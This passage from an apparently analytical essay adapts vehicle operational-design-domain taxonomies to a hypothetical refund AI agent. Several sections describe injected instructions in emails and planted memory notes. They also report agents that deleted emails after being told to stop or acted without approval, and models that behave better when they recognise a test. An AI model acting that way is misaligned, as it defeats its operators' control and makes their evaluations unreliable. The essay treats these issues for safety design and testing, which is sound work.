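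Hidden agents also complicate permissions. Liu warns that a tool server may hold broader credentials than the calling harness has authorised. The shop's £100 limit covers calls from its own agent but might not cover payments that another agent makes on its behalf.

A tester can look for a hidden agent by sending the same request repeatedly. If the agent words its answer differently one time in ten, 20 requests would reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But ordinary programs can also vary their answers, so requiring the courier to announce such a change in the contract is more reliable.

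The equivalent in driving is a level crossing where a keeper opens and closes the gate. The keeper is an actor, but the car only has to detect whether the gate is open. Tools vary by how much they can send back, from those with six possible answers, which are close to a gate, to those that return free text, which are close to a conversation.

### Files, memory and sub-agents that the agent creates

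The refund agent might save a note that the courier marks lost parcels as "exception". In the next session, the harness loads the note before the first email. The note is scenery because it has a lasting address and a format that the shop can specify. It is also part of the subject vehicle, which ISO lists under dynamic elements, because it shapes how the agent behaves.

Liu separates the environment, which is the task world of files, browsers and databases, from the harness, which manages memory. Under this division, the note would belong to the harness alone, but the two categories can still overlap. Liu lists a commercial agent, Manus, that uses its file system as long-term memory, and in such a system a file can be part of both the task and the agent's memory.

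Someone who influences one session may plant an instruction in an agent's notes that changes later sessions, and staff may not notice because, as Liu points out, the altered memory looks like ordinary institutional knowledge. Notes can be unhelpful even without an attacker. In SkillsBench, a benchmark that Liu cites, curated instruction files raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6% across seven combinations of model and harness, while files that the models wrote for themselves made almost no difference or lowered it.

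An ODD should therefore record who wrote each file the agent loads. The shop could let the agent save notes freely but load only those that staff have approved. Liu recommends logging every change to memory and occasionally resetting the memory to a trusted version.

Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, are easier to classify because they count as dynamic whether the shop sees them as part of the agent or as separate parties. Their number is a bigger concern. Liu reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits delegation to a depth of five. If every agent could start three helpers, that limit would still allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 of them. The ODD should limit the total as well as the depth, and state which permissions each helper receives.

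A car may leave ruts in soft ground that it has to drive through on the way back, but it does not write new road signs for itself or build other cars. This is a difference in kind, because a car's developers can study its roads before they write the ODD, while an agent can create a file that did not exist when its developers tested it.

### Load that the agent causes itself

When the courier's website is slow, the cause may be the agent's own requests. A standard formula from queueing theory shows how this can happen. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and a server can handle μ per second with random handling times, the average response time in seconds is

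W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the courier's server can handle 10 requests per second and other customers send 8, the average response takes half a second without any requests from the shop. One copy of the refund agent, sending a request every 28 seconds, makes almost no difference. That is roughly the pace that Emelyanov and colleagues measured per step. Fifty copies would send about 1.8 requests per second and raise the average response time to nearly 5 seconds. If the harness also repeated a tenth of those requests, the average would reach 28 seconds. The agents would send fewer requests while they waited, so the real delay would be shorter, but it would still increase with more copies and repeated requests.

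This case is better described as two linked attributes, response time and request rate, than as one element in two categories. Under the shared-cause criterion, the response time is either a property of the courier's website or an environmental condition. The request rate belongs to the agent. Since each attribute belongs in only one place, the case does not support the second premise.

In this case the agent's speed changes the conditions, which is unusual. Rain may lower a car's permitted speed, but the car has no effect on the rain. An agent that fails when the shop runs 50 copies would therefore pass a test with one copy, so the tester has to use as many copies as the shop plans to deploy.

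Every car also adds a little to the traffic that slows it down. Engineers can ignore this effect for one car among thousands, but a company that sends 200 driverless taxis to the same stadium has to account for it. Software agents differ from cars here only in degree, since a shop can start 50 copies of an agent much more easily than a taxi company can buy 50 cars.

### A connection as the only route

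For a software agent, connectivity is both an environmental condition and part of the scenery. ISO classes it as an environmental condition, although the six-layer model of driving scenes gives digital information a separate layer. A car that loses its signal still has the road and its brakes, but if the refund agent loses its connection, it cannot reach the courier's website, the payment interface or the inbox. If its model runs on a provider's servers, it also cannot choose its next step.

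A car can usually perform a minimal risk manoeuvre with its own equipment, but a software agent may need its connection to stop safely. If the connection fails just after a payment, the agent cannot cancel the payment or tell the staff about it. The harness therefore needs to save each pending action on the shop's own computer and check its outcome once the connection returns.

The ODD can solve the classification problem by separating the route from its quality. The route is the list of services that the agent reaches through each connection, including any backup. It can stay the same for months, so it is scenery. Its quality, measured by latency and the share of failed calls, can change within a minute, so it is an environmental condition.

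Again, the difference is one of degree. Most agents depend on a network, while few car journeys depend on a single bridge. But an agent that edits local files with a model on the same computer does not need a network.

### Sorting by function

Text that works as an instruction and files that the agent writes for itself still fit two categories. One possible response is to sort elements by what they do in the task instead of what they are. Anything that supplies information would be scenery, anything that gives the agent instructions would be dynamic, and anything that slows or interrupts the work would be an environmental condition.

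An email would then be scenery when the agent copies an order number from it, and a dynamic element when the customer uses it to ask for an extra £20. This describes the risk better, but a single sentence in an email can both give the order number and ask for the money. NIST's classification of tools by function had the same problem with the orders database.

The function of a text also depends on the agent that reads it. A hidden instruction that directs one model may have no effect on another. Liu describes AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, in which attack success varied widely with the available tools, the prompt and the target action. If categories depended on a text's actual influence on the agent, a page could move from dynamic to scenery when the shop updated its model. Sorting texts by what they *could* do would be more stable, but it would make all free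 text dynamic.

This reply makes it harder to check that a specification is complete. The shop can list the resources from the harness's log of addresses, but no log records every function those resources might serve. A tester would have to check whether each resource can inform, direct or delay the agent, and could still miss a function other than these three.

### Attributes in several categories

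Another reply is to let one element have attributes in several categories. This fits ISO's draft, whose rule about the correct group applies to *attributes*, not objects. The email's file type would go under scenery, and the question of whose requests count would go under dynamic elements. Each attribute would still belong to exactly one category.

The refund agent's ODD might include these entries:

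| Element | Scenery attributes | Environmental attributes | Dynamic attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Language; file types | None | Who can send it; which requests the agent may follow |
| Tracking tool | Address; list of parcel statuses | Age of the status, if several services share a delayed copy | Whether an agent may answer |
| Notes file | Location; format | None | Whether the agent may load notes that nobody has reviewed |
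| Internet connection | Services it reaches | Latency; share of failed calls | Number of agent copies that use it |

The table takes slightly more work to check than a simple tree, with 12 cells instead of four entries. A reviewer can easily see an empty cell, and "None" shows that the writer considered the question. A missing row is harder to notice, so the shop should compare the rows with the addresses that the agent contacted during trials. ISO's draft requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, and they could use the same table for that check.

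Links between attributes are the larger problem. The ten filled cells form 45 pairs, and the writer has to decide which pairs matter. For example, the number of agent copies affects latency, while the file type of an email probably does not. The writer can express each link using ISO's rules for conditional statements, but the hierarchy does not show where links are missing.

This reply seems the best trade-off for an ODD as small as the refund agent's. It keeps ISO's headings, handles both remaining overlaps, and needs only a few extra checks. A system with hundreds of elements would have too many pairs to review by hand.

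### A network of concepts and relations

An ontology is a formal description of the things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Unlike a tree, it can connect one concept to several others. A customer email could be "stored in" the inbox, "written by" a customer and "able to direct" the agent, and none of these would have to be its main heading.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock argues that a complex ODD needs something more general than a tree. His example is automatic train operation, where software must detect obstacles on the track. He does not arrange the domain in layers, because its areas depend on each other. For example, bad weather changes the number of pedestrians, and the type of line affects how sharp its curves are. A conventional ontology can record that one thing excludes another, but not that it makes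 the other less likely, so he adds probabilities.

#### How the model works

The modeller lists the entities that can occur, such as signals or vehicles, gives each one properties, and divides each property into a limited number of values. Wind, for example, may be strong, moderate, weak or calm. Any situation then falls into exactly one class, according to which entities are present and what values their properties have.

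The model solves the partition problem by dividing up situations rather than elements. An email can be both a resource and a source of instructions without conflict, because "email present, contains an instruction" is one class and "email present, contains no instruction" is another. The argument's first premise requires a partition of elements, which a tester may not need.

Every class also needs a probability, and the number of classes grows quickly. Six properties with four values each give 4,096 classes. Specifying their probabilities separately would take 4,095 numbers, since the last one follows from the rest. Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the frequency of each value on its own, which takes 18 numbers in this example, and a description of how the properties depend on each other. Algorithms then complete the model as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of each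 property depend on those of the properties linked to it.

The dependencies matter because the frequency of each property doesn't determine how often the properties occur together. Suppose that 10% of the refund agent's emails contain a suspicious instruction and 20% come from unknown senders. If these properties are independent, 2% of emails have both, but if every suspicious instruction comes from an unknown sender, 10% do. A test set of 1,000 emails would contain 20 of these most dangerous emails in the first case and 100 in the second.

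#### What it costs

With such a model, a tester can draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many are enough. For an estimated failure rate p and a margin of error d, Wiesbrock gives the approximate number as

n ≥ (z/d)² × p

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the refund agent fails in about 1% of cases and the shop wants to know the rate to within 0.2 percentage points, it needs about 9,600 cases. This gives the tester a clear point at which to stop, which neither the tree nor the table provides.

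But the result is only as complete as the list of entities and properties. In principle, the modeller should divide the classes further until the failure rate is the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, and recommends dividing them as finely as is practical.

Realistic proportions are also a poor guide to what fraudsters will do, because they choose rare cases on purpose. The model can handle this if the shop sets a separate target within a class. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the target, although the detector fails one group. He therefore requires the target to hold for each group. The shop could likewise set a limit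 for emails with hidden instructions, however rare they are.

The model still requires dependencies to form a tree or a set of trees, without loops. Self-caused load is a loop, because slow responses lead to retries and retries make responses slower. Wiesbrock notes that modellers can often break a loop by introducing a common cause. For the shop, this might be the size of the backlog, since a larger backlog raises both the request rate and the response time. The simplified model would show that the two rise together, but not how retries make the delay worse.

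### Operating conditions derived from data

If the shop records enough successful work, it may be able to describe the agent's operating conditions without sorting them under headings. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for doing this and tests it on artificial data and an aviation example.

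Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. For the refund agent, the parameters might be latency, message length and the number of simultaneous writers. The method surrounds each point with a function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets a score from each of the N recorded points, and the method combines these scores:

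α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the ODD if its score α(x) reaches a threshold. If a new case scores 0.5 from one recorded case, 0.4 from another and almost nothing from the rest, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the new case is inside the ODD, although neither recorded case would be enough alone. If developers know that a condition is outside the ODD, the method shrinks the functions around nearby points until that condition scores below the threshold.

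The calculation does not depend on whether latency is classed as an environmental condition or a writer as a dynamic element, so the partition argument does not apply to it. It can also capture combinations that experts might miss, such as long messages that cause trouble only when several people edit the same order.

But someone still has to choose the parameters. An email with a hidden instruction may have the same length and latency as a harmless one. If the shop records nothing about the text's purpose, both emails map to the same point, and the method accepts both. The method also requires every parameter to be on a continuous scale, and it is hard to express who has the authority to approve a refund that way.

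Completeness therefore becomes partly easier to check, because a computer can show which regions of the space contain few recorded cases, and partly harder, because it cannot show that a dimension is missing. Christensen and colleagues divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect each other. Their method learns the ontology from data but still needs someone to supply the parameters. The shop can thus draw the boundary without named categories, but they remain useful as prompts when it decides what to record.

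## Conditions that none of the three categories covers

An ODD writer who relies on the three categories can miss conditions that belong to none of them. Suppose a customer's £140 parcel has disappeared. The payment interface works, the orders database has the structure that the shop tested, and the customer is honest. Every entry under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements is within its limits, but the refund agent is not allowed to pay the refund because it exceeds the agent's £100 limit. Whether an agent should act can also depend on whether its surroundings are real or a test, what state the agent is in, and whether a human supervisor is available.

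### Authority

#### Permissions as zones

Permissions would probably fit best under zones, which ISO lists as scenery. FAME's *Zones* (2024), a glossary entry based on the British specification, includes areas with specific driving regulations, such as school zones and geofenced areas. A school zone can be an ordinary road with a stricter rule, so scenery already contains some rules as well as objects.

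Access to a road zone can also depend on who wants to enter and when. A separate standard, ISO 24311, covers zones that regulators control by geofencing. Its data dictionary includes each zone's boundaries, access conditions, exemptions and the hours when the conditions apply. A city could use it to close a street to lorries from 7 a.m. to 10 a.m. but exempt ambulances.

The shop could describe some permissions the same way. For example, it might ban changes to the orders database from Friday evening to Monday morning while it moves the data to a new server. Like the closed street, the ban has an area, a time window and an exemption, in this case for the engineers.

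A ban that applies only to writing still lets an agent look up orders. Road zones can also restrict particular actions, such as parking, but a car can do only a few things in a zone, while an agent can read, edit, delete or export the same record at the same address. A permission must therefore specify at least who is asking, what action they want, which resource it affects and when, much like subject, action, resource and environment in access control.

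The shop could define a separate zone for every combination. With four services, five actions, four kinds of requester and two periods of the day, it would need 160 zones. A script could check that many, but zones still could not express some permissions. If the agent may pay out at most £500 an hour, its permission to make the next payment depends on how much it has already paid out in that hour, which is not a property of any place. A manager's approval of the £140 refund also changes the permission, although the resource, the action and the time stay the same.

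Permissions also have a different basis from ODD limits. The agent may calculate a £140 refund as reliably as a £90 one, but the shop sets a £100 limit because it does not want to lose more than that on one mistake. Conversely, the agent might have write access to a database of wholesale orders that nobody has tested it on. If the shop recorded both kinds of limit in one field, a reader could not tell whether an entry came from a test or a management decision.

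#### The World Economic Forum's profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, addresses this difference between capability and permission. Many organisations can describe what an agent is able to do but have no consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular workflow. The playbook therefore introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document that covers one deployment in one workflow. A shop that uses the same agent to pay refunds and to order stock would need two profiles.

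The profile has seven sections. The right-hand column below is a proposal and not part of the profile.

| Section | What it records | Nearest counterpart in ISO's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Mission, tasks in and out of scope, owner | None |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data classes, jurisdictions | Scenery and dynamic elements |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions; checkpoints | Zones, in part |
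| D. Controls and enforcement | Access control, monitoring, fail-safe mechanisms | None |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Evidence for release and for wider authority | None |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Drift, incidents, versions | None |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates, triggers for a new review | None |

Section C covers most of what zones cannot. It lists separate permissions for reading, writing, external communication, data exports, financial actions and identity changes, and can cap spending. A register covers "consequential events", such as actions with legal, financial or safety effects. For each one, the writer records the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. The entry for a refund above £100 might require the harness to hold the payment until the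 duty manager approves it, with the finance manager deciding if the duty manager does not answer within an hour.

The playbook also limits an agent called by another agent to what both agents' profiles permit. If the refund agent's limit is £100 and the agent it calls has a limit of £250, the called agent may pay at most £100 when the refund agent asks it to, and up to £250 on its own assignments. A map of zones would not show that the called agent has two limits at the same payment interface.

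An agent may ignore a limit on its authority that exists only as text. In an incident Liu describes, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, kept deleting emails from a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. Those instructions changed only the agent's authority, and the inbox remained the same resource. Liu also reports that agents told to write a plan and wait for approval sometimes carry out the plan without approval. The World Economic Forum requires a technical enforcement point for every boundary of authority. For the weekend ban, the shop should withdraw the agent's write access on Friday evening as well as telling the agent about the ban.

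### Real and test settings

ISO's 2022 draft defined an operational domain as real-world conditions. In the broader 2023 standard, ISO notes that the term can also describe "synthetic conditions for testing". A simulated town can therefore have an operational domain. But none of the taxonomy's attribute headings covers whether conditions are real, so a real town and an accurate simulation of it could have identical descriptions.

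Whether a car is being tested or in ordinary use seldom matters to how it should drive, because its manufacturer wants it to drive the same way in both settings. The distinction matters mainly for interpreting evidence of the car's safety. UN News reports that new global rules require manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

The same tool call by a software agent can pay a real customer or change a number in a mock database. Scenery could cover this difference if each resource had an attribute stating what a write to it does. The payment interface, for example, could be in "test mode", where no money moves, or "live". Each resource needs its own entry because a trial can mix test and live resources. If the shop tests the agent with a copy of the orders database but the courier's real website, any claim the agent files on that website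 is real.

The attribute is useful only if it is accurate. If the shop tells the agent it is in a simulation, but a wrong setting has connected the agent to the live payment interface, the agent would pay out real money on invented claims. A harness should therefore check the setting. For example, it could try to reach the live payment interface before each trial and cancel the trial if the connection succeeds.

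Even an accurate description may not change what the agent does. An entry that reads "live" is only text to the model, and the agent could disregard it just as the OpenClaw agent disregarded the instructions to stop. When asked separately, it might even answer correctly that a payment would cost the shop real money, and still make the payment. During trials, the shop should therefore give the refund agent credentials that cannot move money.

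Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and the World Economic Forum advises organisations to allow for deceptive behaviour during evaluation. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will look too good. Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of assignments when it believes it is in a test and in 2% otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of

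0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in live use would be 2%, about four times as high. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, since an agent may be more reckless when it believes it is in a simulation. Such an agent would be most dangerous when it mistook a live system for a test. The agent's belief about the payment interface is part of its own state, so it cannot be recorded as an attribute of the interface.

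### The agent's own state

#### Operational design conditions

Vehicle engineers use the term operational design condition (ODC) for a set of conditions wider than the ODD. IVASA (2026), in a test protocol for intelligent driving, limits the ODD to external conditions such as roads, traffic and weather. Its ODC comprises the ODD, the vehicle's state, the driver's state and any other necessary conditions. The ISO standard uses the same term in the title of Annex A, which adds "vehicle internal aspects" to the ODD. A note in the main text refers readers to the annex for factors other than the ODD that constrain a driving system.

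China has a national standard for ODCs, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025). OpenODC, an open-source project that transcribed it, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five cover external conditions, one the driver and passengers, and one the vehicle. Another Chinese standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), allows a driving system to be active only under its ODCs, and gives a sudden drop in tyre pressure as an example of a severe vehicle failure. A car with a flat tyre on a dry, empty road could therefore be inside its ODD but outside its ODCs.

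*The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the operational design condition (ODC) can replace the operational design domain (ODD), because a vehicle's internal status also determines whether it can drive safely. Practitioners interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (2022), a study of automated driving, likewise named the condition of sensors and actuators as a major gap in the ODD.

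#### Environment, harness and platform

For software agents, Liu adds a third part, the platform, to the division between environment and harness. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent, such as an app marketplace. The environment is nearly all scenery under the tests proposed earlier. Liu divides the harness and the model inside it into eight layers, from the choice of model to the controls that let a person interrupt it. Permissions, saved sessions and approval gates all belong to these layers, so a description of the environment alone would leave them out.

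The harness can change results considerably even when the model and tasks stay the same. In WildClawBench, a benchmark that Liu cites, GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in the Claude Code harness and 56.8% in Codex. MiMo V2 Pro's score differed by 18 points between two harnesses. Liu warns that such comparisons are not clean estimates of a harness's value, and newer models may depend less on the harness. But a shop's old test results may not hold after it replaces its harness.

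#### What the harness can measure

The agent's state could formally fit under dynamic elements, in ISO's entry for the subject vehicle. The agent is an actor, its model version is one of its attributes, and people may add attributes if they justify the placement. But few readers would look for a model version there, and the placement would not make every part of the state measurable.

In the Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation requires that the driving system be able to continuously identify every element in its ODCs. This requirement is also a useful test for the refund agent, where the harness would have to identify each element.

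| Part of the agent's state | Can the harness identify it? | Sample limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, if the provider reports it with each reply | Only versions that the shop has tested |
| Harness configuration | Yes, by comparing files with the approved copy | Only the approved configuration |
| Memory | In part; it can list the notes but may not know whether they are true | Only notes that staff have approved |
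| Remaining context | Yes, by counting tokens | At least 20% free before a payment |
| Belief that the setting is a test | Not reliably | None; restrict the agent's access instead |

The model version can change during an assignment, because Liu's layers include fallback routing, which sends requests to another model when the usual one is unavailable. An outage at the provider, an environmental condition, would then replace part of the agent in the middle of a refund. The shop should either test the fallback model too or have the agent stop when the usual one fails.

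Context is the text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the refund agent's model could hold 200,000 tokens and each step added 4,000, the context would be full after 50 steps, or about six refunds at 7.8 steps each. The harness would then have to compact it by deleting old tool results and having the model summarise the rest. Liu notes that compaction always loses information, although commercial products usually keep track of the task well.

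A backlog of 100 refunds would add about 3.1 million tokens and require about 15 compactions. Suppose the shop has told the agent at the start not to pay customers who have an open dispute with their bank. If each compaction has a 1% chance of losing this instruction, the chance that the agent loses it before the end is

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

The shop can avoid the problem by starting a new session for each refund or by having the harness add the rule again at every step. But a tester who tried only single refunds would never see the problem.

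The agent does not always have to stop when its own state is outside the limits. A majority of the practitioners in *Setting AI in context* also wanted a description of conditions outside the ODD in which a system performs less well but remains safe. When less than 20% of its context is free, for example, the refund agent could still look up orders and draft replies but make no payments.

### The availability of a supervisor

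ISO's 2022 draft leaves the role of the driver or dispatcher out of the ODD, although ISO allows a safety operator or dispatcher to monitor the ODD's attributes during trials. The final taxonomy has no heading for either. The definition in BSI's *Safety driver* (2023) includes "enforcing the operational design domain" among the driver's duties, which suggests that the British standards body also treats this person as overseeing the domain rather than as part of it.

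Others include people among the conditions for safe operation. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted ODDs to cover the driver's behaviour, including whether the system can operate with an intoxicated or distracted driver. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, treats the driver and the automation as one integrated system. This makes sense at level 3, because the car can hand control to the driver, which is unsafe on any road if the driver is asleep.

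#### Presence and workload

A manager who approves refunds acts in the agent's setting, so she counts as a party and could be a dynamic element. The standard's wording would suit this, since an operational domain can include the "requisite presence" of certain traffic. The shop's ODD could likewise require at least one manager on duty, and the harness could check whether one has logged in.

Presence does not guarantee supervision, however. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers get tired, may lack the expertise to judge an action, and tend to defer to a machine's recommendation. An agent may also act faster than anyone can review. The manager's workload, as a share of her time, is

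copies of the agent × refunds per hour × share referred to her × hours per review

If ten copies of the agent each handle 16 refunds an hour and refer 5% of them, the manager receives eight cases an hour. Each review takes five minutes, so she can review 12 an hour and is busy about 67% of the time. The queueing formula used for the courier's server gives an average of 15 minutes from referral to decision. If the agents refer 10%, she receives 16 cases an hour, and 32 are still waiting after an eight-hour shift unless she starts approving them without reading. A requirement that she be on duty is met in both cases, so the ODD should also limit her workload.

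The shop can also measure the quality of her reviews. The Forum recommends regular exercises with cases whose correct answers are known. The shop could add one forged claim to every 50 referrals and reduce the number of agents if she misses more than one forgery in ten.

#### Doing without the supervisor

A system can also be designed so that its safety does not depend on a supervisor. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies this idea to remotely driven vehicles, which may lose their connection to the operator. It limits the ODD to conditions in which the vehicle can reach a safe state by itself through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

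The refund agent could hold any payment that needs approval and tell the customer when to expect an answer. The manager's absence would then delay refunds but not make them less safe. This works because most customers can wait a day for their money. It would work less well for an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, since a payment could go through while the agent waits for approval to block it. For that agent, a supervisor who can answer within minutes may be a condition for safe operation.

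### Whether these conditions belong in another document

One reply is that nobody should expect an ODD to contain these conditions. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* quotes China's proposal, made during work on the UN rules, for a footnote that would have limited the ODD to the vehicle's external environment and left room for a different term to cover all conditions. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, also separates the subjects to some extent. It lists operational design domains, failure situations and interactions with users as different topics. By contrast, some taxonomies for AI systems make governance a top-level category.

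Keeping two documents lets managers and testers make changes independently. A manager may want to lower the refund limit within hours of a fraud, while testers should change the ODD only when they have new evidence. If both limits were in one document, the manager might have to wait for the testers, or the testers might have to sign a document that others could change without them. Liu similarly argues for approving the model, the harness configuration and the application separately.

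Dividing the documents strictly into external and internal conditions would be harder, because ISO's ODD already includes the speed of the subject vehicle. The shop's equivalent of speed is the spending rate, which is limited to £500 an hour while staff are on duty and £100 at night. The ODD would contain the spending rate, and the other document would contain the staff rota. If the shop stopped staffing Sundays and updated only the rota, the harness might keep the £500 limit on a day when nobody was watching. ISO's conditional statements express relationships between ODD attributes, so they could cover this case only if staff availability were also an attribute.

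A similar problem arises when the provider replaces the model. The tests behind the ODD were done on a different agent, but every line still appears valid because the shop's website, customers and network connection have not changed.

The operational design domain (ODD) and the authorisation record can therefore work as two documents only if the harness checks both before it acts. Suppose an agent's ODD covers messages in English, and its authorisation record allows refunds of up to £100. The table shows four refunds that the agent might consider while a manager is on duty.

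| Refund | Inside the ODD? | Authorised? | Should the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90, English message, tested model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £140, English message, tested model | Yes | Only with approval | After a manager approves |
| £90, Polish message, tested model | No | Yes | No |
| £90, English message, untested fallback model | Yes, if the ODD lists only external conditions | Yes, if the record lists only permissions | No |

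Both documents would allow the last refund, although nobody has tested the agent about to pay it. Each document should therefore name the model and harness versions it applies to. The Forum's profile records the version and configuration at release, but this stops the payment only if the harness compares that record with the model running now.

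## Top-level categories used for vehicles and other machines

Vehicle engineers also disagree about where a machine's permissions and its own condition belong, and about most of the rest of ISO's scheme. Researchers have sorted the surroundings of cars, tractors and drones into four to seven top-level categories. Each group was solving a particular problem, which developers of software agents may not share.

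### A checklist drawn from real products

In 2018, two years before the British specification, there were many examples of ODD elements but no framework for classifying them. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) therefore developed one in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They started from products, identifying 24 planned driving systems, such as Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot, and inferring their limits from marketing material, test videos and the known weaknesses of their sensors. They used their own judgement where manufacturers had published too little. Their framework has six categories and 22 subcategories.

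| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road types, surfaces, edges and geometry |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits; traffic, from minimal to rush hour |
| Objects | Signs and signals, road users, animals, debris |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles, roadside sensors and a remote operations centre |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, its effects on the road, fog and dust, light |
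| Zones | Geofenced areas, school zones, legal regions, areas with poor satellite reception |

The taxonomy also serves as a checklist. In the checklist for a hypothetical traffic jam system, divided highways are marked "yes" and urban and rural roads are marked "no".

The boundaries between these categories are loose, but good prompts matter more in a checklist than strict boundaries. The taxonomy lists a school zone's lower speed limit under both operational constraints and zones. It lists pedestrians and cyclists both as road users and as obstacles that are not road users. Thorn and colleagues call the taxonomy descriptive, not normative, and expect that other groupings are possible.

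"Objects" differs most from ISO's headings because it covers whatever the vehicle has to detect and respond to. It puts a stop sign and a police officer's hand signal in the same subcategory, whereas ISO would class the sign as scenery and the officer as a dynamic element. For the refund agent, the same approach would group the courier's terms of use, a manager's note and a customer's email, since all three can contain instructions. This suits instructions in text better than dividing things by whether they can move.

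Connectivity has its own category because it can determine where a system can operate. A slow shuttle, for example, may rely on messages from traffic lights about their timing. The taxonomy also includes a human supervisor, but only through the remote operations centre that the vehicle connects to.

### Layers for test scenarios

The six-layer model began as a way to describe test scenarios, not ODDs. Researchers in PEGASUS, a German project on motorway driving, developed it from an earlier four-layer model. As the model grew, elements kept moving between layers. Road markings, for instance, went from the first layer to the second. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) moved them back to the first and set out a consistent version that also covers cities.

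| Layer | Examples | Can change during a scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Course of the road, markings, signs, traffic lights | No |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps | No |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, a fallen tree | No |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people, animals, a rolling ball | Yes |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Yes |
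| 6. Digital information | Messages between vehicles, signal strength, the colour of a traffic light | Yes |

#### Rules for placing an element

The main rule is that layers 1 to 3 describe space and only the higher layers describe change over time, meaning change that someone could observe during the scenario. A standing tree belongs in layer 2. While it is falling, it has a trajectory and belongs in layer 4. If it lies across the road for the whole scenario, it belongs in layer 3.

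Scholtes and colleagues also allow different properties of one object to belong in different layers. A traffic light's position is in layer 1 and its colour in layer 6, which resembles the division that Ulbrich and colleagues attributed to Geyer and colleagues and then rejected. If the right layer is unclear, the property goes where it has the most influence. A red light slightly illuminates the street, which would suit layer 5, but it affects traffic far more, so its colour belongs in layer 6. Classifying properties instead of whole objects is also the best solution for the refund agent's emails.

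Each property should ideally stay in one layer, but Scholtes and colleagues accept an exception for the visibility of a road marking. It belongs in layer 3 if snow covers the marking throughout the scenario, and in layer 4 if the snow gradually covers it. They also set no upper limit on how long "temporary" can last. An earlier version of the model used one day, but German guidance on road markings suggests 180 days and building rules suggest three months, so they recommend deciding case by case.

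The model excludes anything that depends on who is looking or driving. A road's friction coefficient depends on the tyre as well as the road, so the model records only the surface and whether it is wet or icy. The same rule would help an ODD writer. Whether a web page is hard to read depends on the reader, since Ishmam and Marino's redesigns affected models but not people. The ODD could instead record that a page draws its buttons as pictures, and a tester could then find out whether a particular agent can handle such pages.

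#### Why digital information is separate

The sixth layer is separate because a message can differ from the facts and because a vehicle needs special hardware to receive it. If a car brakes for a traffic jam, the jam and the braking belong in layer 4, however the driver learned of it. If a message warned the car, the message and its content belong in layer 6. A tester can therefore describe a false warning as a message in layer 6 with no jam in layer 4.

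A "digital information" heading would be useless for the refund agent because it would cover nearly everything the agent can read or change. The difference between a message and a fact matters more for the agent than for a car, because a car can often check a warning with its own cameras, while the agent cannot look at the customer's doorstep. The courier's "delivered" status, the customer's complaint and the delivery driver's photograph are all messages about one parcel, and they may conflict. The ODD could state which of these the agent may rely on and when it must pass a conflict to staff. Testers could then include cases where the tracking page is wrong.

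### Merged and shortened taxonomies

By the early 2020s, researchers had enough taxonomies to start combining them. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Mendiboure and colleagues compared existing taxonomies, found that all were related to SAE's J3016, and proposed six joint categories: physical infrastructure, scenery, environmental conditions, traffic conditions, digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities.

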